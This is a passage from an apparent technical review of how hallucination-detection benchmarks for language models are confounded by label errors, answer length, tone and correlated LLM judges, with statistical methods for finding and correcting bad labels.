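Some of the poor results in PARALLAX may arise because the labelled answers came from other models. RAGTruth's answers come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three Llama 2 models, none of which are among Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 12 models. If Llama-3.3-70B read those answers, its hidden states would reflect how it processes another model's text, not its uncertainty while writing. If it wrote new answers, the old labels would not apply to them, and scores would probably be near 0.50.

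Other researchers have handled this differently. *LUMINA* (2025) describes tests on Llama3-8B that used the model's own answers, which another team had generated and annotated. To run SelfCheckGPT, Niu and colleagues drew extra samples from the model that had written each answer. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.67 in their test and 0.54 in PARALLAX, though the two versions also checked consistency in different ways.

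The small test set may also have affected the result. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth answers, about 31% of them hallucinated, and set aside 100 for testing. With 100 such answers, a detector that guesses at random will usually have an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62, so a moderately useful detector could look no better than chance.

### Constructed and natural hallucinations as test items

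When benchmark builders use constructed hallucinations, they can choose how many errors to include and know where they are. But the true and false texts often have different authors, as in HaluEval, so a detector can learn to recognise the author. Matching the texts' length doesn't remove every difference in style. In MedHallu, where a model wrote false versions of medical conclusions, word count alone separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.710, while six surface features, including word count, reached 0.821.

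Chandak and colleagues found a similar problem in general-knowledge tests. A classifier given only the answer options was right on 39% of questions in MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. MMLU-Pro is a version with more options, and GPT-4-turbo wrote the additional false answers. The classifier was right on 41% of its questions, where guessing gives 10%.

If one model writes all the answers and people label them afterwards, recognizing the model doesn't help to guess the labels. It does help in RAGTruth, which combines answers from six models with very different hallucination rates. In question answering, people found hallucinations in 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers and 510 of Llama-2-7B's. Ranking answers only by their model's hallucination rate gives an AUROC of 0.73 for question answering and 0.78 for summaries. Ranking by both model and task gives 0.84 across the whole dataset.

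A detector trained on RAGTruth could therefore score higher by recognising each model's style, which may account for some of the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B's score of 0.83. Style is less likely to explain GPT-4-turbo's 0.76, because Niu and colleagues prompted it without training it on the labels. Calculating AUROC separately for each answering model would remove this advantage.

Benchmark builders can also keep existing questions and replace the constructed answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 17 datasets, including HaluEval. Each tested model wrote its own answers, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them. This removes the difference between ChatGPT's false answers and the short reference answers, and it lets detectors measure a model's uncertainty about its own output. The drawback is that every label now comes from an LLM judge. The models' answers can also still differ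 in length, which may affect both the judge's label and the detector's score.

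## Answer length as a confound

Length can predict the label even when one model writes all the answers and nobody asks it for false ones. The labelling rule may penalise long answers, including correct ones, which would give a detector undeserved credit for responding to length. Long answers also make more claims, so they may be more likely to include a false one. In that case, the labels can be accurate and length is a genuine warning sign.

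### How ROUGE-L penalises long answers

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". An answer of $n$ words that contains all $r$ words of the reference in order has a ROUGE-L score of $2r/(n+r)$. This correct 12-word reply therefore scores $2/13\approx 0.15$ and fails at the usual threshold of 0.3.

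When the reference is one word, an answer can have at most five words to score 0.3 or higher, and at most three to score 0.5 or higher. When the reference is two words, the limits are 11 and 6 words. Janiak and colleagues found that answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct.

A short false answer can be labeled correct. For example, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" because one of its two words matches. The label errors therefore depend on answer length, and this correlated label error benefits a detector whose score rises with length.

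Many detectors are sensitive to answer length. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens gets 0.59 and one of 20 tokens gets 0.12, so the longer answer looks less certain. Perplexity averages over tokens to avoid this. But *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found that perplexity fell as Llama 3.1 8B's outputs got longer, so longer answers looked more certain instead.

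### Why longer answers can contain more errors

Suppose each claim in an answer has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one false claim is

$$1-0.98^n.$$

If a benchmark labels an answer as hallucinated when any of its claims is false, longer answers are more likely to get that label. Suppose each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false. The chance that an answer contains at least one false claim is then 10% for an answer with 5 claims and 55% for one with 40. If half the answers have 5 claims and half have 40, using length alone to predict which are hallucinated gives an AUROC of 0.76, even if every label is right.

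Zhao and colleagues found a real length effect when they asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100 to 500 words. Longer biographies contained more facts, but the share that were supported fell from about 94.5% in the shortest to 90.5% in the longest. This is probably because the model used its most reliable knowledge first. Accuracy fell more when it kept writing about one topic than when it moved between topics.

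Errors within a biography were close to independent. A fact was slightly more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect did not extend to later facts. When Zhao and colleagues falsified the first sentence and let the model continue, the accuracy of the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point. Errors may still cluster in certain biographies, such as those of obscure people, in which case fewer answers would contain an error than the formula predicts.

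The formula also assumes that annotators fail an answer for a single false claim. Zhang, Feng and Zhou argue in *Averaging Bias* (2026) that people often accept a summary if most of its sentences are right. They had five LLM judges rate every sentence, then compared the human label for the whole summary with the average rating and with the lowest one. If annotators rejected summaries for a single error, their labels should follow the lowest rating. In AggreFact-Other, a collection of labelled summaries, the human labels followed the average more closely for all five judges. A reviewer also checked 28 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries people had accepted, and confirmed errors in 22 of them.

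The rest of the evidence is weaker. The result was just as consistent on HaluEval's summaries, but those labels come from how each text was made, not from human judgment. On the other two datasets, the average fitted better for only three of the five judges. Annotators who apply the strict rule but overlook some errors would also produce this pattern, since they are more likely to catch a summary with several errors than one with a single error. If annotators noticed only a fifth of errors, as in Cecil and Freedman's medical study, they would fail 2% of the 5-claim answers instead of 10%, and 15% of the 40-claim answers instead of 55%.

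*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* reports that one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% in the longest. The increase could come from longer responses making more claims, harder requests, a biased labelling rule, or all three.

### Replacing ROUGE-L labels with a judge's

Janiak and colleagues tested how much detector scores depend on the labelling rule. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA, and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, which the models were not shown). They prompted the models to answer "as briefly as possible", either with no examples or with five examples of short answers. They then labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

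The table shows AUROC for the prompt without examples, averaged over the three datasets. Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely the meanings vary. Length-normalised entropy also samples several answers, but uses their token probabilities. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet use the model's hidden states.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
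|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length alone | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length alone beats all six detectors on both models. With the judge's labels, length ranks fourth on Llama's answers and third on Mistral's, while semantic entropy ranks first on both. Three detectors score slightly higher on Llama's answers with the judge's labels than with ROUGE-L labels.

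The paper's abstract reports drops in AUROC of up to 45.9%. That figure is for perplexity on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues divided the difference by the lower score, but dividing by the original score gives a drop of 31%.

The 0.852 may be misleading. None of the 108 AUROC values in the full results for this prompt is below 0.5, although several detectors were near chance. This suggests that Janiak and colleagues reversed any detector that ranked answers the wrong way round. They report that Mistral's perplexity tended to fall as its answers got longer, whereas ROUGE-L tends to label long answers as hallucinated. A detector that treats high perplexity as a sign of hallucination, as is normal, should therefore have done badly on those labels. The high score may have come from a reversed detector that treats confident answers as likely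 hallucinations.

#### The check against human labels

Three annotators labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Janiak and colleagues chose the answers to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. The published precision, recall and agreement match these counts:

| | ROUGE-L | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged, out of 70 | 67 | 67 |
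| Correct answers flagged, out of 130 | 100 | 24 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| $\kappa$ with the human labels | 0.14 | 0.72 |

ROUGE-L missed few hallucinations but flagged most correct answers as hallucinations. One passage of the paper describes the opposite, with high precision and many missed hallucinations, but the published scores contradict it.

The way the 200 answers were chosen makes both rules look worse than they would on a random sample, because at least one rule is wrong whenever they disagree. That selection doesn't affect the figures for all of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open without examples in the prompt. ROUGE-L labelled 7.8% of those answers correct and the judge labelled 39.0% correct, so the two rules disagreed on at least 31% of them.

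#### Correlations with length and the repetition experiment

EigenScore had a correlation with answer length of 0.83 on Llama's answers and 0.89 on Mistral's. The correlations were 0.76 and 0.80 for eRank, and 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. If hallucinated answers tend to be longer, a good detector's scores would also correlate with length, but less strongly than this. When length alone has an AUROC of 0.64, even a perfect detector would have a correlation with length of only about 0.25, assuming equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers and bell-shaped length distributions with equal spread.

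To isolate the effect of length, Janiak and colleagues duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added words but no new content. AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. It also rose on the other two datasets.

The ROUGE-L formula suggests why. A correct three-word answer to a question with a one-word reference scores 0.50 and passes. If the answer is repeated once, it has six words, scores 0.29 and fails. A correct one-word answer still passes after four repetitions, with a score of 0.33. Repetition therefore ties the labels more closely to the answers' original length, which helps any detector that responds to length. The paper does not name the detector. It also gives no results with the judge's labels, so the experiment is evidence of a flaw in ROUGE-L but does not test judges.

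#### Length-only baselines

Janiak and colleagues also tested three baselines that use only length. The table shows the baselines' average AUROC with the judge's labels and the prompt that included examples.

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
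| Standard deviation of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Average length was second only to semantic entropy on Mistral's answers. The standard deviation of length is less relevant to whether long answers are riskier, because it is zero if a model gives the same answer ten times, however long that answer is. It is a crude measure of consistency, which may be why it worked well on Llama's answers.

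### Seven labelling rules compared

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven labelling rules, four models and four question sets. The rules included word-overlap measures, comparisons of numerical text representations, a Qwen2.5-72B judge, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. Changing only the labelling rule changed the methods' ranking. Answer length alone was competitive under the word-overlap and representation-based rules, but came last under the judge and AlignScore.

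To see which rules were more accurate, Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The questions were split equally among TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. The judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human labels. The usual form of ROUGE-L depended heavily on answer length, and its agreement with the human labels changed sharply with the threshold.

The next best rule used only ROUGE-L's recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer in the same order. It passed an answer only if the answer contained all of those words in that order. Extra words cannot lower recall, so the reply about *Pride and Prejudice* would pass. The drawback is that an answer listing several guesses, such as "1811, 1812 or 1813", would also pass.

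The annotation guideline limits what these results show about length. Annotators had to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference. They could not use their own knowledge, and they had to accept extra details that did not contradict the reference. Many false details would therefore be accepted, so the extra claims in a long answer would seldom change its label. Length could rank last as a predictor of errors under this rule and still predict errors when answers are judged on factual correctness.

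Santilli and colleagues also plotted the rules' scores against answer length, and the scores from AlignScore and the judge varied little with it. The plots include only answers on which all four annotators agreed, so they leave out the hardest cases. In the 900-answer experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, where false details did count, even the best judges disagreed with the annotator much more often on long answers.

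### Why the two studies disagree about length

Both studies found that length does very well under ROUGE-L. They differ on how useful it is with a judge's labels.

| | Santilli and colleagues | Janiak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requested answer | One brief but complete sentence | As brief as possible |
| Models | Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, two versions of Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B |
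| SQuAD questions | With the passage | Without the passage |
| Judge | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o-mini |
| Refusals | Treatment not stated | Labelled hallucinated |
| Length measures | Tokens or characters in one answer | Length of one answer, average and standard deviation over ten |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In Janiak and colleagues' main comparison of length baselines, the length of a single answer also came last of eight methods on Llama's answers. The stronger results came from Mistral and from baselines that use ten samples, and Santilli and colleagues did not test the ten-sample baselines. Both studies tested the same version of Mistral-7B, but Santilli and colleagues averaged over four models, which could hide a strong effect in one of them.

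The prompt is a likely cause of the remaining difference. Correct and incorrect answers may have similar lengths if every answer has to be a complete sentence, but a model that can reply with a single word may do so when it is correct and add explanations when it is wrong. Consistent with this, Janiak and colleagues found that adding five examples of short answers to the prompt raised the AUROC of length under the judge's labels in five of six model-dataset combinations.

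Refusals explain part of the effect for Llama. With examples in the prompt, it refused to answer 692 of 3,610 NQ-Open questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers labelled hallucinated. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information" is longer than a typical correct answer of a word or two. If every refusal was longer than every correct answer, length would have an AUROC of 0.57 on the other answers, compared with the published 0.69 on all answers. A plain refusal would not be a hallucination under either factual correctness or reference faithfulness.

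Refusals cannot explain the result for Mistral on TriviaQA, because the model refused only 11 of 3,842 questions, yet length still had an AUROC of 0.73. The extra-claims effect is also unlikely to explain it, because the judge mainly compared answers with a short reference and its prompt included an example of a longer answer that should pass. GPT-4o-mini may have wrongly rejected some long answers. The human check found more false alarms than misses, but Janiak and colleagues did not break these errors down by length. To separate the explanations, researchers could give one model the same questions with both prompts, leave out refusals, and have people label the answers.

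### Controlling for length

The most direct way to control for length is matching, where each hallucinated answer is compared with correct answers of about the same length. Matching works poorly when the two groups hardly overlap in length. In the 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings described in *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), the hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the others 35.0. Three quarters of the hallucinated answers have at least 55 words, while half of the others have 25 or fewer, so matching would discard many answers.

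Stratifying means dividing answers into groups by length and calculating AUROC within each group. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four length groups, so differences in length explain little of its performance. AUROC fell to 0.865 in the longest tenth of the outputs, but that figure is uncertain because it is based on only 31 outputs.

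Sometimes another variable, such as the type of request, affects both length and the label. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) had six models interpret 856 chest X-rays in response to three types of request. Ranking all 15,408 outputs by length gave an AUROC of 0.782. Within each type, the AUROC was 0.789 for possible diagnoses, 0.645 for general descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions about a specific finding.

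Even the 0.789 may have little to do with length. One of the six models, BiomedCLIP, selects findings from a list instead of writing free text. Its outputs averaged 128 characters for the diagnosis request, compared with 1,399 to 2,752 for the other models. It also had a lower hallucination rate, 79% compared with 97% to 99%, and produced about two thirds of the outputs without hallucinations. A rule that checked only whether an output came from BiomedCLIP would have an AUROC of 0.77. The comparison would have to hold both the model and the request fixed to show whether length matters.

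#### Partial correlation

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, used partial correlation to check a simple detector for length effects. The detector measures how strongly a model favours one option for the first meaningful token of its answer. Its AUROC averaged 0.820 across three models and two datasets of 1,000 questions each, against 0.793 for a method that samples ten more answers and compares their meanings.

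Confidence was lower for longer answers. This could mean that the detector responds to length, or that longer answers were more often wrong and the detector recognised them as such. If $x$ is confidence, $y$ is length and $z$ is correctness, the correlation between confidence and length after controlling for correctness is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

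For example, suppose confidence correlates at −0.16 with length and 0.60 with correctness, and length correlates at −0.24 with correctness. Correctness accounts for $0.60\times(-0.24)=-0.144$ of the −0.16, and the partial correlation between confidence and length, controlling for correctness, is about −0.02.

| Dataset | Model | Correlation with length | After controlling for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
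| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.05 |

On PopQA, correctness accounts for most of the relationship between answer length and confidence. On TriviaQA, most of the relationship remains for two of the models after adjusting for correctness, so the detector seems to respond partly to length itself. The effect is small, since length explains at most 6.5% of the variation in confidence even before the adjustment.

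This method cannot detect a biased labelling rule. A Qwen2.5-14B judge produced the correctness labels, and if it wrongly rejected long answers, that bias would look like a real difference in correctness. Researchers need human labels for answers of different lengths to rule this out.

#### When the control removes real signal

In the earlier example with 5-claim and 40-claim answers, a detector that only counted claims would have an AUROC of 0.76 overall but 0.50 among answers of the same length. Length is a useful signal for someone deciding which answers to check, because the longer ones are riskier, and reporting only the length-controlled score would hide it. But a researcher who wants to know whether the detector can recognise a false claim needs the length-controlled score, because the overall score alone could make the detector look more sophisticated than it is.

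Vashurin and colleagues offer a correction that tries to keep the real effect. They fit a straight line that predicts a detector's uncertainty score from output length, then subtract the prediction $\hat{u}$ from the actual score $u$. This is enough for machine translation, where they found little relationship between length and quality. For summaries and arithmetic problems, where quality did vary with length, they fit a second line that predicts quality, $\hat{q}$, and use

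$$u_{\text{corrected}}=u-\hat{u}-\hat{q}.$$

If longer answers tend to be worse, $\hat{q}$ is lower for them, so subtracting it raises their uncertainty scores. The correction usually helped detectors that depended strongly on length and made little difference to one that compared the wording of several samples. It assumes that both relationships are linear and that the quality labels are accurate. If those labels came from ROUGE-L, the second line would put the bias against long answers back into the detector.

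### Confident tone and writing style

Tone can affect human labels in a similar way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully labelled a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowd workers found fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones.

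Tone reversed one comparison. Crowd workers found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong. These results exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers when the models were told to be cautious. The main weakness is that the researchers treated their own labels as the truth and already suspected that tone would matter.

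Other features of an answer can influence judgments of its accuracy. Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers some answers that belonged to a different question. The workers marked more factual errors in these answers, although the researchers had told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the question. Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors the workers reported, but the researchers themselves found fewer errors in complex answers.

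Tone becomes a confound when it affects both the labels and the detector's scores. If annotators are too suspicious of cautious answers, a detector that treats phrases such as "I'm not sure" as signs of hallucination would look more accurate than it is. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style could similarly link an LLM judge's errors to the confidence models express in words, but they did not test this.

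## Statistical models that find and correct bad labels

People found most of the label errors described so far by rereading the answers. Statistical models can find some bad labels from patterns in votes or scores, and can correct a benchmark's result using a small human-checked sample. Each model works only if labels go wrong in the way it assumes.

### Reliability and construct validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and it has construct validity if it measures what its builders say it does. Kappa measures the reliability of human labels. A low kappa also limits validity, because labels that vary between annotators cannot closely match the truth. But a high kappa does not guarantee validity, because consistent labels can still be wrong. A ROUGE-L threshold, for example, always gives the same answer the same label, yet it rejected most of the correct answers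 in the human check by Janiak and colleagues.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a safety benchmark. A prompt in Australian slang asks for a scheming character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". Models that wrote about an actual bird scored better than models that understood "bird" to mean a woman. Repeating the test would probably give similar scores, even though the scoring rewards models for misunderstanding the prompt.

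Bang and colleagues require a hallucination benchmark's scores to vary more between models than between repeated runs of one model. This requirement tests whether the scores are reliable, but it can't establish that they measure hallucination, because a general-knowledge quiz could also meet it.

Statistical models mainly improve reliability, because they flag labels that do not fit the other labels. If every annotator follows a guideline that counts true information missing from the reference as a hallucination, a model fitted to their votes may estimate faithfulness to the reference very precisely, but it will not show that the benchmark was supposed to measure factual correctness.

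### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority voting gives careful and careless annotators the same weight. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) devised an alternative for medical records. It estimates each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true response.

Suppose that 30% of answers are hallucinated and that the annotators' error rates are already known. Three annotators label one answer:

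| Annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Vote | Chance of this vote if hallucinated | Chance of this vote if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | hallucinated | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | correct | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | correct | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The probability that the answer is hallucinated is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.9\times0.4\times0.4}{0.3\times0.9\times0.4\times0.4+0.7\times0.1\times0.7\times0.7}=\frac{0.0432}{0.0775}\approx0.56.$$

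The model therefore rejects the two-to-one majority label, but only by a small margin. If 20% of answers were hallucinated instead of 30%, the probability would be 0.42 and the model would keep the majority label.

In practice, the error rates and true labels are both unknown, so the method alternates between estimating one and estimating the other. It can start by setting $p_i$, the probability that answer $i$ is hallucinated, to the share of annotators who voted that way. If $v_{ij}$ is 1 when annotator $j$ votes "hallucinated" and 0 otherwise, the next estimates are

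$$\text{sensitivity}_j=\frac{\sum_i p_i v_{ij}}{\sum_i p_i},\qquad \text{specificity}_j=\frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)(1-v_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

When $p_i=0.56$, for example, A's vote counts as 0.56 of a correct detection and 0.44 of a false alarm. The average of all the $p_i$ becomes the new overall hallucination rate. The method then recalculates every $p_i$ as in the example above and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

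Statistical models can catch errors that a majority vote would miss, as in the earlier example of five annotators who each notice only 20% of errors. Suppose each annotator also wrongly flags 1% of correct answers, and 30% of all answers are hallucinated. If only one of the five flags an answer, the probability that it is hallucinated is still 0.79.

#### Where Dawid-Skene fails

The model needs votes from at least three annotators. Two annotators' votes on an answer can form four combinations, whose frequencies provide only three independent numbers because they sum to one. But the model has five unknowns: the hallucination rate and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity. With a third annotator, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. Even then, swapping the meanings of "hallucinated" and "correct" fits the votes equally well, so researchers have to assume that most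 annotators do better than chance.

The basic model also assumes that each annotator has the same error rates on easy and hard answers, and that annotators make mistakes independently for a given true label. Subtle errors violate both assumptions. If three annotators all flag only the 8 obvious errors in the earlier example of 100 passages, the model estimates that just 8% of the passages contain an error and that every annotator is perfect.

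LLM judges share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task close to judging reference faithfulness. The majority vote of 100 people served as the correct label. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they carry about as much information as

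$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth $9/(1+8\times0.391)\approx2.2$.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items. Judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, Dawid-Skene and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct labels. Reweighting votes cannot correct an item that every judge got wrong, and there were 51 of these, compared with fewer than one expected if errors were independent.

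Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But adjusting for human disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the gap on the main dataset.

Dawid-Skene also assumes that answers fall into discrete classes. The organisers of SHROOM concluded that hallucination is a matter of degree, which would violate this assumption. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a competing method for combining LLM judges, derives a lower bound on Dawid-Skene's error when quality is continuous.

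### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from the analysis of exams and gives each item its own difficulty. The test takers can be models answering questions, or detectors and LLM judges labelling fixed texts. A test taker passes an item if its output matches the published key or label. In the two-parameter version, the chance that test taker $m$ passes item $i$ is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}},$$

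where $\theta_m$ is the test taker's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $a_i$ is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The method estimates ability from all the items together, so a few wrong keys hardly affect it.

Suppose an item has a yes-or-no label, $a=1$ and $b=0$. Reversing the label turns every pass into a fail:

| Ability | Chance of passing, right label | Chance of passing, wrong label |
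|---|---|---|
| −2 (weak) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 (average) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 (strong) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The last column fits the same formula with $a=-1$, so an item that weak models pass and strong models fail probably has a wrong label. If an item is hard but correctly labeled, weak models fail it too.

Truong and colleagues used a related test on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, safety and other subjects. If a model's average score adequately summarizes its ability, models that pass one item should be more likely to pass any other. They flagged items that correlated poorly with the rest, and reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 84% of the checked items had real flaws.

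Many flaws were in the grading. One mathematics grader accepted "\$7" but rejected "\$7.00", so models that wrote prices as the question did lost points. Word-overlap rules have the same kind of fault when they reject a correct answer for its wording.

### The 2026 audit of language-model benchmarks

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied the theory to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a model can pick the best response from a set. The other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics.

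They removed 137 items with tied or invalid leading answers and 1,685 on which all the generative models agreed, leaving 19,164. They then fitted a four-parameter formula,

$$P=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}},$$

in which $c_i$ is the chance that a very weak model matches the label and $d_i$ is the chance that a very strong one does. They fitted each item once with $d_i=1$ and once with $d_i=0$, and flagged it if $d_i=0$ explained the results better. In that version, the chance of matching the label falls towards zero as ability rises.

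#### How many flagged items were wrong

The method flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no single right answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, precision was 95%, not counting those with no single right answer.

These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.4, not with human reviewers. The method flags a label when strong models disagree with it, and GPT-5.4 also read strong models' arguments for and against each label. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but the remaining models may share its mistakes.

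By the same measure, the method missed many bad items. About 710 of the flagged items were bad, but so were 3% of the 18,290 unflagged items, or roughly 550 more. A much simpler method, counting how often the ten strongest models reject a label, was almost as precise, at 91.5% for the top 200 items and 78.6% for the top 874.

Land and Bikel read about 520 of the more strongly flagged items to describe the kinds of error, but did not calculate an overall share confirmed by hand. They also checked 27 items by hand that every generative model had failed, and judged 22 to be mislabelled and 5 to have no single right answer. The main analysis excludes these 27 items because the method cannot compare strong and weak models when all of them fail.

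#### Kinds of error

The most common errors came from mechanical labelling rules. RM-Bench, for example, pairs a short response with a longer one that contains a deliberate error. Some of the short responses contain so little information that the longer, flawed one is more useful. In RewardBench, an older LLM judge had preferred a long list of Japanese business customs that included the false claim that women are expected to lead meetings.

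Other errors came from earlier datasets. In one question, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in 30 days. The answer in the original key is 150. A later multiple-choice version kept that answer and left the correct one, 240, out of the options. A third group of items had duplicate options or depended on a convention, such as whether the geometric mean of 8 and −10 is undefined or a complex number.

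#### The factuality items

The audit included the 380 factuality items in RewardBench 2 but no benchmark with yes-or-no hallucination labels. Each factuality item has one ordinary GPT-4o response and three that GPT-4o was told to write with subtle errors. An item stayed in the benchmark only if two LLM judges agreed on which responses were accurate.

The method flagged 37 of these items (10%). Land and Bikel read the 20 most strongly flagged and found that about half were mislabeled, or roughly 3% of the 380. Some of these would not count as errors if the labels measured only factual correctness. When a user asked for a description of a "frozen Venusian planet", the preferred response explained that Venus is hot. The reviewers called this a mislabel because the user wanted an imaginary planet, but the response was not false.

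### When strong models share an error

If strong models share a misconception that weak models lack, a correct label can look wrong. Six of the 165 items from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fit this pattern. Land and Bikel suggest that weak models guessed while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong answer. They assumed the labels were right because experts had written and checked the questions, so some of the six labels could actually be wrong.

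Models can unanimously reject a correct label. In one factuality item, a user asked for ten flashcards about genetics, and every generative model rejected the response labelled as best. That response ignored the requested format but was more factually accurate. The alternative followed the format but described two genetics tools incorrectly, so the published label was right for a hallucination benchmark.

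*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly the errors of model judges correlate on RewardBench 2. The average correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, compared with 0.20 among five smaller open models. The correlation across companies was about the same as among three Gemini models, so using judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors.

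Wrong labels could explain much of the 0.56 correlation among the three judges' errors. The judges disagreed with about 8% of the labels. If 4% of the labels are wrong and the judges' real mistakes are independent, all three will usually reject the same wrong labels, which alone produces a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among their ten main judges, but those judges were wrong on over a third of the items, so label errors affect their correlation less.

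Votes and labels alone cannot show whether strong models are all right or all wrong, so the method can flag items for people to check but cannot supply the new labels. It also needs many models or detectors. In the audit, precision among the top 100 items was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with 7. The 22 detectors in the PARALLAX study would therefore be a small panel, especially since many of them use the same hidden states.

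Agreement with wrong labels can also show that a model has learned a benchmark's mistakes. One model in the audit, Skywork-Reward V2, matched 78% of the labels flagged as wrong in the response-comparison benchmarks, while similar models matched 38%. Its training data is not public, but may have included the labels or closely related data.

### Correcting a rate from a small checked sample

If people can check only a few hundred answers, they can still estimate how often the labels are wrong and correct a model's hallucination rate. Solving the earlier formula for the observed rate gives

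$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

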